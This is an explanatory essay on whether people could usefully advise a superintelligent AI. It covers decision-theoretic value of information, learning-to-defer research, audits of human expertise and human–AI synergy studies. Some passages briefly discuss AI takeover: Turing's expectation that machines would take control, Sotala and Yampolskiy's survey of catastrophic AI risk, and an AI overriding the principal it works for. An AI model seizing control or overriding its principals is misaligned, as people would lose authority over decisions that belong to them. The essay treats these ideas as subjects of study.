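# Could people usefully advise superintelligent AI, and what human roles would remain?

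## What would it mean for a person to advise a superintelligent AI?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one. People have argued since the nineteenth century about what place humans would have beside such machines. One question is whether a person, or an AI model standing in for a person, could give a far more capable system advice that would improve its decisions. Another is whether people should keep some role in those decisions even if their input improved nothing.

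Suppose a city hands the redesign of its water network to a superintelligent AI. The AI has the pipe maps, the pressure readings, forty years of repair records and a better grasp of hydraulics than any engineer. While working on the plan, it asks a woman who lives at the end of an older main whether her tap runs brown after heavy rain. Her answer might supply a fact that no sensor recorded. If the AI instead asks whether she would accept weaker pressure for a smaller bill, it is asking for a preference, which it can't work out from hydraulics. She might also be the person on her street who can explain to the neighbours why the plan digs up the park. And as a voter, she may have the right to reject the plan, whether or not she understands it.

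### How far above human ability

How much her answer could add depends on how capable the AI is, and writers differ on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the dangers of advanced AI and proposed remedies, notes that most accounts of superintelligence are informal and quotes two. The mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, "however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in nearly every area, and counted wisdom and social skills among those areas as well as scientific creativity.

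Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes wisdom and tact, so anyone who expects people to stay useful because machines lack these qualities is predicting that superintelligence, in this sense, will not arrive. But the definition does not require a system to have every piece of information. A system can reason better than everyone on Earth and still not know, for example, what comes out of a particular tap.

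Political definitions tend to be looser. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* applies "superintelligence" to AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their September 2026 bill, includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. An AI at that level could take advice from people for the same reasons that colleagues take it from one another, so the difficult case is an AI well ahead of everybody.

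As of December 2026, AI is better than people in some respects and worse in others. Models work as agents, alone or in large teams, using tools to take actions such as running code and sending messages. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They still fall short of human professionals on much ordinary paid work. Researchers can observe what happens when people help these systems, which provides evidence about the value of human advice. But the systems are not superintelligent, and input that helps a system with uneven abilities might be useless to one without weaknesses.

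The AI companies intend to build systems more capable than today's. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the legal scholar Kolt (2026), notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the firm a superintelligence research company before anything else, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic envisions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Kolt grants that there are serious reasons to doubt whether anyone can or should build superintelligence, but thinks it prudent to work through the consequences anyway.

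### Who informs whom, and who decides

The woman at the end of the water main had four things to offer. They differ in which way information travels and who makes the final decision, but they are easy to confuse because all four put a human "in the loop".

| Role | Who informs whom | Who decides | In the water example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The person informs the AI | The AI | She reports brown water after rain |
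| Interpreter | The AI informs the person, who informs other people | The other people, about what to believe or do | She explains to the street why the park has to come up |
| Source on human wants | The person informs the AI about preferences | The AI | She would take weaker pressure for a smaller bill |
| Principal | The AI reports to the person | The person | She votes the plan down |

An adviser is someone whose input may change another party's decision. An interpreter explains an AI's results or reasoning to other people. A source on human wants is close to an adviser, but tells the AI what people care about, a subject on which people are more credible than they are on technical matters such as pipes, though Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological research finding that people are unaware of many of their own values. A principal is the party that an AI acts for and that has authority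 over it.

The clearest distinction is between an adviser and a principal. An AI can ignore an adviser without doing anything wrong. If the resident says that her water runs brown, and good measurements show that it does not, the plan should follow the measurements. An AI that ignores its principal has taken a decision that belonged to someone else, even if its own choice was better. So evidence that people give poor advice is a strong reason to doubt their value as advisers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they should be principals.

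The word "consultant" can mislead here because it may refer to either the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an overview of ways to classify AI agents, describes a scale on which the AI is the consultant and contributes something substantial, but only when a human calls on it. It also describes a scale on which the user is the consultant, and the agent plans and does the work over long stretches.

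The second scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). It has five levels, each named for the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant gives the agent feedback, preferences and general direction. The consultant may be unable to take over the agent's work or edit its output directly, though in the worked example the user can still pause the agent and ask for changes. The consultant is therefore an adviser and a source of information about preferences, and keeps a little of the principal's authority. Under the paper's definition, the user may also be another AI, so a model could act as consultant on a person's behalf.

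Feng and colleagues argue mainly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. This affects how to interpret the evidence, because an AI that asks people many questions may do so only because its developers wanted it to.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of what an agent asks people for, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns to examine why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clear up a vague request in another 13%. Both are mostly questions about what the user wants. It stopped for missing passwords or other access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%, which are matters of permission. In 21%, it stopped to gather diagnostic information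 or test results, the category closest to factual advice. When people interrupted the agent, their most common reason (32%) was to volunteer missing technical context or a correction.

I would not rely heavily on these percentages as a measure of usefulness. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, the users were mostly programmers, and the percentages do not measure whether the answers improved the software. Anthropic concedes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

 

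The agent needed less help as it improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so if people give better systems harder work, the questions may continue for some time.

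### The claim that AI will need people

The hope that machines will always depend on people is older than computers. Samuel Butler gave an early and much-quoted version in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863. Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves much faster than plants or animals, and predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

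Butler expected this to be fairly comfortable. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to deliver their young, feed them, repair them and make the dead ones into new machines. This work is care and maintenance rather than advice, and Butler thought machines would depend on it only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". He noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. The letter ends by demanding war to the death against every machine, even though Butler had expected mutual need to keep the peace.

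In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that people could act as interpreters for intelligent machines. In a BBC broadcast quoted in Gonçalves (2023), *Irony with a Point*, he told intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do, "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". He did not expect this role to last long, since he thought the machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another BBC broadcast that year, also quoted by Gonçalves, he raised the possibility that people could keep authority over the machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that humanity would still feel humbled. Gonçalves reads the remarks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who guarded their standing, so the offer of work may have been partly a joke.

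In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was drafting the survey later published with Roman Yampolskiy, looked for stronger versions of this argument. Sotala had a category called "They Will Need Us" for claims that AI is no great danger because it will always need something humans have and will therefore preserve them. The category was almost empty, so Sotala asked readers of an online forum for examples. The few entries included Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. One reader replied that even if Lucas were right, an AI would hardly regret wiping out humanity over the loss of someone to confirm a single arithmetical sentence.

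The other replies did not explain why a superintelligence would need advice from people. One reader argued that it would study its own origins closely, partly to work out what alien minds might be like, but good records could serve that purpose as well as living people. Another passed on two thoughts from the novelist Vernor Vinge: that old dependencies are very hard to remove from a complicated system, and that humanity would make a decent backup, since people would build the machines again if all of them vanished. Being a backup is a real use for people, but it doesn't require anyone to ask their opinion. Some readers mentioned gratitude or respect towards humanity as the AI's maker, which would be a motive for sparing people but not a reason to need them.

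Sotala asked for reasons to think that an AI which destroyed humanity would lose something it could not replace. The request excluded the separate argument that an AI might profit more from trading with people than from destroying them, for which Sotala already had sources. The same distinction applies to advice. An irreplaceable adviser knows something that the AI cannot find out in any other way, while other advisers are worth paying only as long as they cost less than the alternatives, which get cheaper over time.

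The published survey's review of reasons to do nothing about AI risk had no "They Will Need Us" heading. One failed search for a good argument is weak evidence that none exists. Sotala was also asking what would keep humanity alive, which is a much higher bar than advice has to meet. An AI could do perfectly well without people and still avoid digging a trench in the wrong street by asking one resident a question.

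### Being useful and being well treated

Even if an AI really needed people, that would not guarantee them a good life. Butler compared people in this position to cattle and sheep, which farmers feed and shelter because they are useful, and then eat. Several of the forum's readers were also uneasy about this, and one asked why an AI that needed humans might not kill them anyway.

Usefulness can also be temporary. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, which peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to under two million by 1924 as the combustion engine replaced them. Clark writes that the other horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Developers even have a reason to remove the need for people. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that as AI takes over parts of a research project,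 the parts that still require people become the bottleneck, so removing those parts speeds up the rest of the project.

Even if people had nothing to contribute to an AI's decisions, the AI might still owe them something, and they might still be entitled to a say. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a comparison with retirement, in which societies let old people keep their wealth after they stop producing, though the young could in principle band together and take it. The comparison shows that people treat one another decently for reasons other than usefulness, but not that an AI would do the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that it would unless its makers had managed to give it suitable values.

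There are also reasons to keep people involved that do not depend on improving the AI's result. Feng and colleagues note that people sometimes gain from doing a task themselves when an agent could do it for them, as a language learner does by writing the translation. Similarly, the resident would still have a claim to a vote on her own water supply even if the AI could predict her answer to every question it might ask.

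## When can a weaker adviser help a stronger decision maker?

Decision theorists have had a way to price advice since the 1960s. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after hearing the advice, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who trace the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work of 1961, use it to decide when an AI agent should put a question to its user. In symbols:

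V₀ = maxₐ E(U | a)

V(y) = maxₐ E(U | a, y)

Value of information = Σ P(y) V(y) − V₀

Here *a* is an action open to the AI, *U* is how good the outcome is, and E means expected value. *V₀* is the expected value of the AI's best action now, and *V(y)* is the expected value of its best action after hearing the answer *y*. The sum runs over all possible answers, each weighted by P(y), the probability the AI assigns to it before asking.

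Suppose the AI redesigning the water network estimates a 20% chance that an old main is corroded. Replacing the main costs $30,000. Leaving a corroded main costs $100,000 in later repairs, and leaving a sound one costs nothing. Without advice, the AI should leave the main alone, at an expected cost of $20,000. Suppose also that the resident's tap runs brown if and only if the main is corroded. If the AI asked her, it would pay $30,000 one time in five and nothing otherwise, an average of $6,000, so her answer is worth $14,000.

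Small changes to the example would make her not worth asking. If a sensor has already detected the corrosion, she has nothing to add. If a replacement costs $110,000, the AI should leave the main in the ground whatever she says. If it costs $15,000 to reach her, the AI should decide without her. An adviser who is no cleverer than the AI is therefore worth consulting when she knows something the AI does not, her answer could change the decision, and the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking.

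The AI has to judge all this before it hears the answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats a source of advice as worth buying exactly when its expected reduction in loss exceeds its fee. A question can therefore be worth asking even if the answer turns out to change nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also allows for answers that matter because they give permission. An AI may need to ask "May I dig here?" even when the reply contains no new information about pipes, but whoever answers is acting as a principal rather than an adviser.

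The value of information is never negative for an ideal decision maker, because the decision maker can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about people who receive advice from AI, and warns that real users may give the advice too much or too little weight. The same caution applies when people advise AI, because an AI that trusts a poor adviser too much will do worse than it would with no advice.

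### Right 95% of the time, advised by someone right 70% of the time

Suppose an AI and a human adviser each answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, and the AI gets 95% right while the adviser gets 70% right. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong than on the others.

If the AI is equally sure of every answer, the advice doesn't help. The AI and the adviser disagree on 32% of the questions, with the AI right on 28.5% of all questions and the adviser right on 3.5%. When the adviser objects, the AI should therefore still be 89% confident in its own answer. It should never switch, because it can't tell which objections are correct.

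Now suppose that the AI's reliability varies and that the AI can tell when it is less reliable. It is 99% reliable on easy cases, which make up nine in ten, and 59% reliable on hard ones, so it still averages 95%. The adviser remains 70% reliable on both. The AI should therefore follow the adviser only on the hard cases, which raises its accuracy on them from 59% to 70% and its overall accuracy from 95% to 96.1%. If each correct decision is worth $1,000, each consultation on a hard case is worth up to $110.

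| AI's reliability on its hard cases | Overall accuracy alone | Overall accuracy with the adviser | Most a consultation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 95.0% | 96.1% | $110 |
| 65% | 95.6% | 96.1% | $50 |
| 70% | 96.1% | 96.1% | $0 |
| 80% | 97.1% | 97.1% | $0 |

The value of advice falls by $10 for every percentage point of accuracy that the AI gains on its hard cases, and reaches zero when its accuracy on them is 70%. By then the AI's overall accuracy has risen by only 1.1 points. An overall accuracy of 95% or 96% is therefore a poor guide to whether advice is still useful. That depends on how the AI compares with the adviser on the cases where the AI would ask for advice.

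The example also depends heavily on the AI knowing which cases are hard. If it flags a tenth of its cases for advice but half of those are actually easy, its average reliability on the flagged cases is 79%, and it would do better to ignore the adviser on all of them. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged cases must be hard before following the adviser improves the AI's reliability.

Current AI systems are not obviously good at judging their own reliability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. A superintelligent AI would presumably judge its own reliability much better, but there would probably also be fewer cases in which a person could outperform it.

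### The rule for handing a decision over

An AI that follows the adviser on every hard case is deferring, because it lets the person's answer stand. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) show that the best rule for a fixed model is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. If each wrong decision loses $1,000, the AI in the example has an expected loss of $410 on a hard case, compared with $300 for the adviser, so it should defer if asking costs no more than $110. On an easy case the AI's expected loss is $10, so it should keep the decision even if asking is free.

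Lin and colleagues emphasise that this is different from asking for help wherever the AI is most uncertain. The AI may be least sure about rainfall in 2050, but the resident at the end of the main can't forecast it either. Asking her about her tap may help even if the AI is fairly sure about it, because she can turn it on and look.

An AI has to learn where a particular person is reliable. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a training method in which the model adapts to the expert it will work with. According to Lin and colleagues, the paper also shows that some common confidence-based training methods can fail to find the best rule for when to defer, even with unlimited data.

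People's performance also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when the expert seems to be getting worse. If the 70% adviser drops to 58% by late afternoon, advice that was worth $110 in the morning is then worth nothing.

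If an AI treats an opinion as advice instead of deferring to it, the AI can weigh how sure the adviser sounds, check the reasons or notice a misunderstanding before deciding. In the simple example this makes no difference, because the adviser says only yes or no and the AI's best response on a hard case is always to follow that answer.

### What it costs to ask

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several AI agents that share one busy human. They count the interruption, the time spent answering, the delay while a task waits, and the work an agent does to find the answer itself. Because the agents compete for one person's attention, a question that looks worthwhile on its own may hold up a more important one.

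The option of searching matters most for a very capable AI. Wang and colleagues assume that the records may not contain the missing information, and that each search can miss it even if they do. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain it, and a 50% chance that a search finds it when they do, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If that search fails, the records are less likely to contain the information, so the next search has about a 17% chance. If that fails too, the chance drops to 10%. At some point, asking a person becomes the better choice. Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since it can keep working while the person answers.

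A person's advice is worth no more than the cost of getting the same information another way. In the earlier example, the advice was worth $110 compared with having no help at all. If a $20 laboratory test would supply the same information, the AI should pay the adviser no more than $20. An AI that is good at finding things out will often have a cheap test available.

### When the adviser makes the same mistakes

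So far the adviser has been equally reliable on the AI's easy and hard cases, but real advisers often find the same questions difficult as the AI does. An adviser might be right 72% of the time on the AI's easy cases and 52% on its hard ones, which still averages 70% overall. The AI needs help on the hard cases, but it is already right 59% of the time there, so this adviser's advice is worth nothing. Another adviser might be right 69% of the time on the easy cases and 79% on the hard ones. This adviser also averages 70%, but each consultation on a hard case is worth up to $200.

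Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Imagine an AI that is 80% sure of an answer when two advisers, each right 70% of the time, tell it that it is wrong. If the advisers reached their views independently, the AI's confidence should fall to 42% and it should switch answers. If the second adviser merely repeated the first, its confidence should fall only to 63%, and it should keep its answer. An AI that mistook the copy for an independent opinion would abandon an answer that is probably right.

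Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far people and image-recognition programs share errors. They asked 145 participants to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and gave the same 4,800 images to five programs. Participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the programs gave a probability for every category. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the correlation between any two judges' underlying scores. It was about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs.

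That difference can make a weaker human a better partner for a machine than a second, stronger machine. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a human–machine pair beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This test is stricter than asking whether the pair beats each member working alone, and it suits an AI that could always run another model instead of consulting a person. The mixed pairs passed only when the human and the machine were about equally accurate, within a fairly narrow band. That band would be wider, though still limited, if their errors were entirely uncorrelated.

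Their mathematics shows why the gap matters. Call the strength of a judge's signal the amount by which the right category stands out from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in that judge's scores. Set the machine's strength at 1, the human's at *s* and the correlation between them at *ρ*. With equal noise, their formula for the strength of the best combination becomes:

Combined strength = √((1 + s² − 2sρ) / (1 − ρ²))

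If *ρ* equals *s*, the result is exactly 1, so the human adds nothing. For example, a person whose signal is 40% as strong as the machine's adds nothing if the correlation is 0.4, but would raise the combined strength by about 8% if their errors were independent of the machine's. At the same correlation, a person with an even weaker signal could help, because an ideal system could use their answers to estimate the noise that the person and the machine share, and subtract it. That would require very precise knowledge of how the two sets of errors are related, and it is closer to using the person as an instrument than to taking advice.

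These were image-recognition programs from before today's language models, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But the benefit of combining judgments depends on both skill and shared errors in other settings too. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when older language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies. The models agreed with one another about which items were hard more than they agreed with human experts. The team deliberately avoided the strongest models available, because a far superior partner may leave a human with nothing to add.

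### Testing whether an expert knows something extra

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a weaker adviser can help. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two factors. An algorithm sees only one factor but uses it precisely, while an expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low. The algorithm can be much more accurate overall, but the expert's judgement still contains information about the factor the algorithm doesn't see.

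Experts may also use different information without using it well. In one task reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. The AI relied more on whether a face flickered, while the people relied more on whether someone with dark skin was present, which looks more like bias than expertise.

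Alur and colleagues therefore test whether the expert's judgement still helps to predict the outcome once the algorithm's inputs are known. They find pairs of cases with identical inputs, which no algorithm restricted to those inputs could tell apart. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, and they repeat this across all the pairs to produce 1,000 shuffled sets. If the expert used only the inputs, the shuffled judgements should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real judgements do better than almost all the shuffled sets, the expert was using information beyond the inputs.

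Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to come back within that time.

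By this measure the doctors were right 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these bad outcomes, and so they caught 99% of the dangerous cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate, at 60%, and would have caught 98% of the dangerous cases.

But the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions within each pair would have created errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. A doctor might have learned, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not account for blood thinners, and the patient's records might not mention them.

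The evidence that the doctors knew something extra is strong, but this knowledge affected few decisions. In the other 956 pairs, a swap did not change the number of errors. Compared with random swapping, the doctors' choices avoided about 40 errors among 2,000 patients. The test may also be flawed because it assumes that a decision does not affect the outcome it predicts, which Alur and colleagues acknowledge as a general limitation. Admitting a patient could make urgent treatment more likely, which would make the admission look correct. In these hospitals a different specialist usually chose the treatment, which reduces the problem.

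### Why a pass does not carry over to a better-informed AI

The result shows that doctors had information missing from nine particular measurements. It applies to any algorithm limited to those nine, however sophisticated, but not to an AI that also has a tenth. If the data also recorded whether patients take blood thinners, two patients who used to look identical might no longer match. If that difference explains why the doctor admitted one and sent the other home, the doctor's advantage disappears. Researchers would need a new test for an AI that could read the full notes, watch the patient walk in and ask its own questions, and that test would have to count all of this information among the AI's inputs.

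The new test might be difficult to run, because the original version needs pairs of identical or very similar cases, and no two patients look alike once the AI's data are rich enough. The follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), avoids this problem by grouping cases that a chosen class of algorithms cannot usefully distinguish, even if their data differ. Within such a group, every algorithm's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome. If the human's judgement is clearly related to the outcome there, using it will improve on every algorithm in the class.

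One of their trials compared eight leading image-recognition models with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the models. All eight models predicted a collapse for every patient in a group of 148 (29.6% of the total). The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in that group, but they also missed some real cases.

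Like the models, these radiologists saw only the X-ray. Their advantage came from reading the same image differently, so a better model might remove it without any new data. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the accepted answers, so a mistake common among radiologists would have counted as correct.

The follow-up paper addresses the possibility of better models in another trial. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, a timed puzzle game, and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time and the algorithm 72.2%, but the human guesses still added information that no algorithm in a very large class could supply. The class consisted of short decision trees, chains of at most five simple questions about 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, so it doesn't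 include an AI that can examine the photograph itself.

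## What happens in experiments when people are added to a stronger AI?

On average, a person working with an AI does better than the person alone, but worse than the stronger of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this pattern when they combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Researchers call it augmentation when the combination beats the person alone, and synergy when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is a good reason for people to use AI, but only synergy would be a reason to add people to a very capable AI to get better results.

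### What the averages show

The 420 papers yielded 1,955 effect sizes. An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in a common unit, so that minutes saved, marks gained and errors avoided can all go into one average. The unit here is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, and s is the typical spread of scores within the groups (their pooled standard deviation). J is a correction slightly below 1 that stops small samples from exaggerating the difference. If test scores have a spread of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

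People with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61. In most of these experiments, the experimenters didn't measure how the AI did alone, so it might have done better than the combination. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow that comparison. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments cut the shortfall to 0.20, which is still clearly different from zero.

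The same team found much the same thing two years earlier in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The two analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
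| Combination compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the comparison with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The 2024 analysis also split the results by which partner was stronger. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell 0.27 short of the better partner, but in open-ended creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, it came out 0.19 ahead. There were only 34 effect sizes for creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance.

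The results behind these averages vary widely. For synergy, an estimated 97.7% of the variation in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error (a measure called I²), so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Comparing the combination with the better partner also slightly understates synergy, because the better partner's score in an experiment may be partly due to luck.

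AI agents did almost all the work for the 2026 analysis. They searched 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an AI from a different company recheck another 30. It agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but the audits were small, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so the analysis probably provides little evidence about the best AI systems of late 2026.

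### Overruling the AI at the wrong times

One experiment in the 2024 analysis asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69% of the time. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever a person overrules the AI, exactly one of them is right. If people overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 reviews, for example, they would have been right 8 times and wrong 12 times, which accounts for the four-point drop from the AI's score.

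The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone managed 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which would explain why the results depend so heavily on which partner is stronger.

Doctors and other professionals also make poor use of AI that outperforms them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. In one trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another study, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

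People also trust AI too much. In another study that Margondai and colleagues cite, radiologists reading mammograms were right about 80% of the time, but this fell to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions they believed came from an AI. Recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

Some of these failures may reflect how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

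When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30). When people got an explanation without feedback, the pair fell short of that standard by 0.31. The positive estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it is plausible that people need to see an AI fail a few times before they can tell when to overrule it.

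### Arrangements that do better

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, and studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, and their average effect size (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

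*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a more detailed test, which compared ways of fact-checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

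Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 62%, and used the workers' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences and the workers on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. As in the earlier invented example of a weaker adviser, the workers were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where it was unsure.

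The workers did better again when they could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Their majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When they saw the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence, they too often followed wrong verdicts.

In a later round, more practised workers checked facts better without assistance, and combining their unaided votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

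Routing sentences to people produced a real but modest gain. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Each sentence also had to be checked by several people. If a better AI were right on 71% of its doubtful sentences, unaided workers like those in the initial round would add nothing.

People and AI may also achieve more together through conversation than through one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. Some used GPT-4o, which was right 71% of the time alone, and others used the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 39% of the time alone. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. After adjusting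 for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

Riedl and Weidmann call this gain over a person's score when working alone "synergy", although most researchers would call it augmentation. But people with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

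The same method gave a very different result in an older experiment, where 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. They did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong.

That contrast is good evidence that the form of the exchange matters. It is weaker evidence about very capable AI, because both chat models are far behind the best models of late 2026. People may have helped partly by prompting the model to check its work, which newer models often do unasked.

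### How long people kept their edge in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. Ozymandias (2019), a player who wrote a short history of human–computer team events, dates the first to June 1998 in León, Spain, where Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, two of the world's best players, could each consult a computer during their games. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments with $132,000 in total prizes let anyone enter with any mixture of people and programs. Players called a human–computer team a centaur. Amateurs who were good at working with computers played as well as grandmasters with powerful machines.

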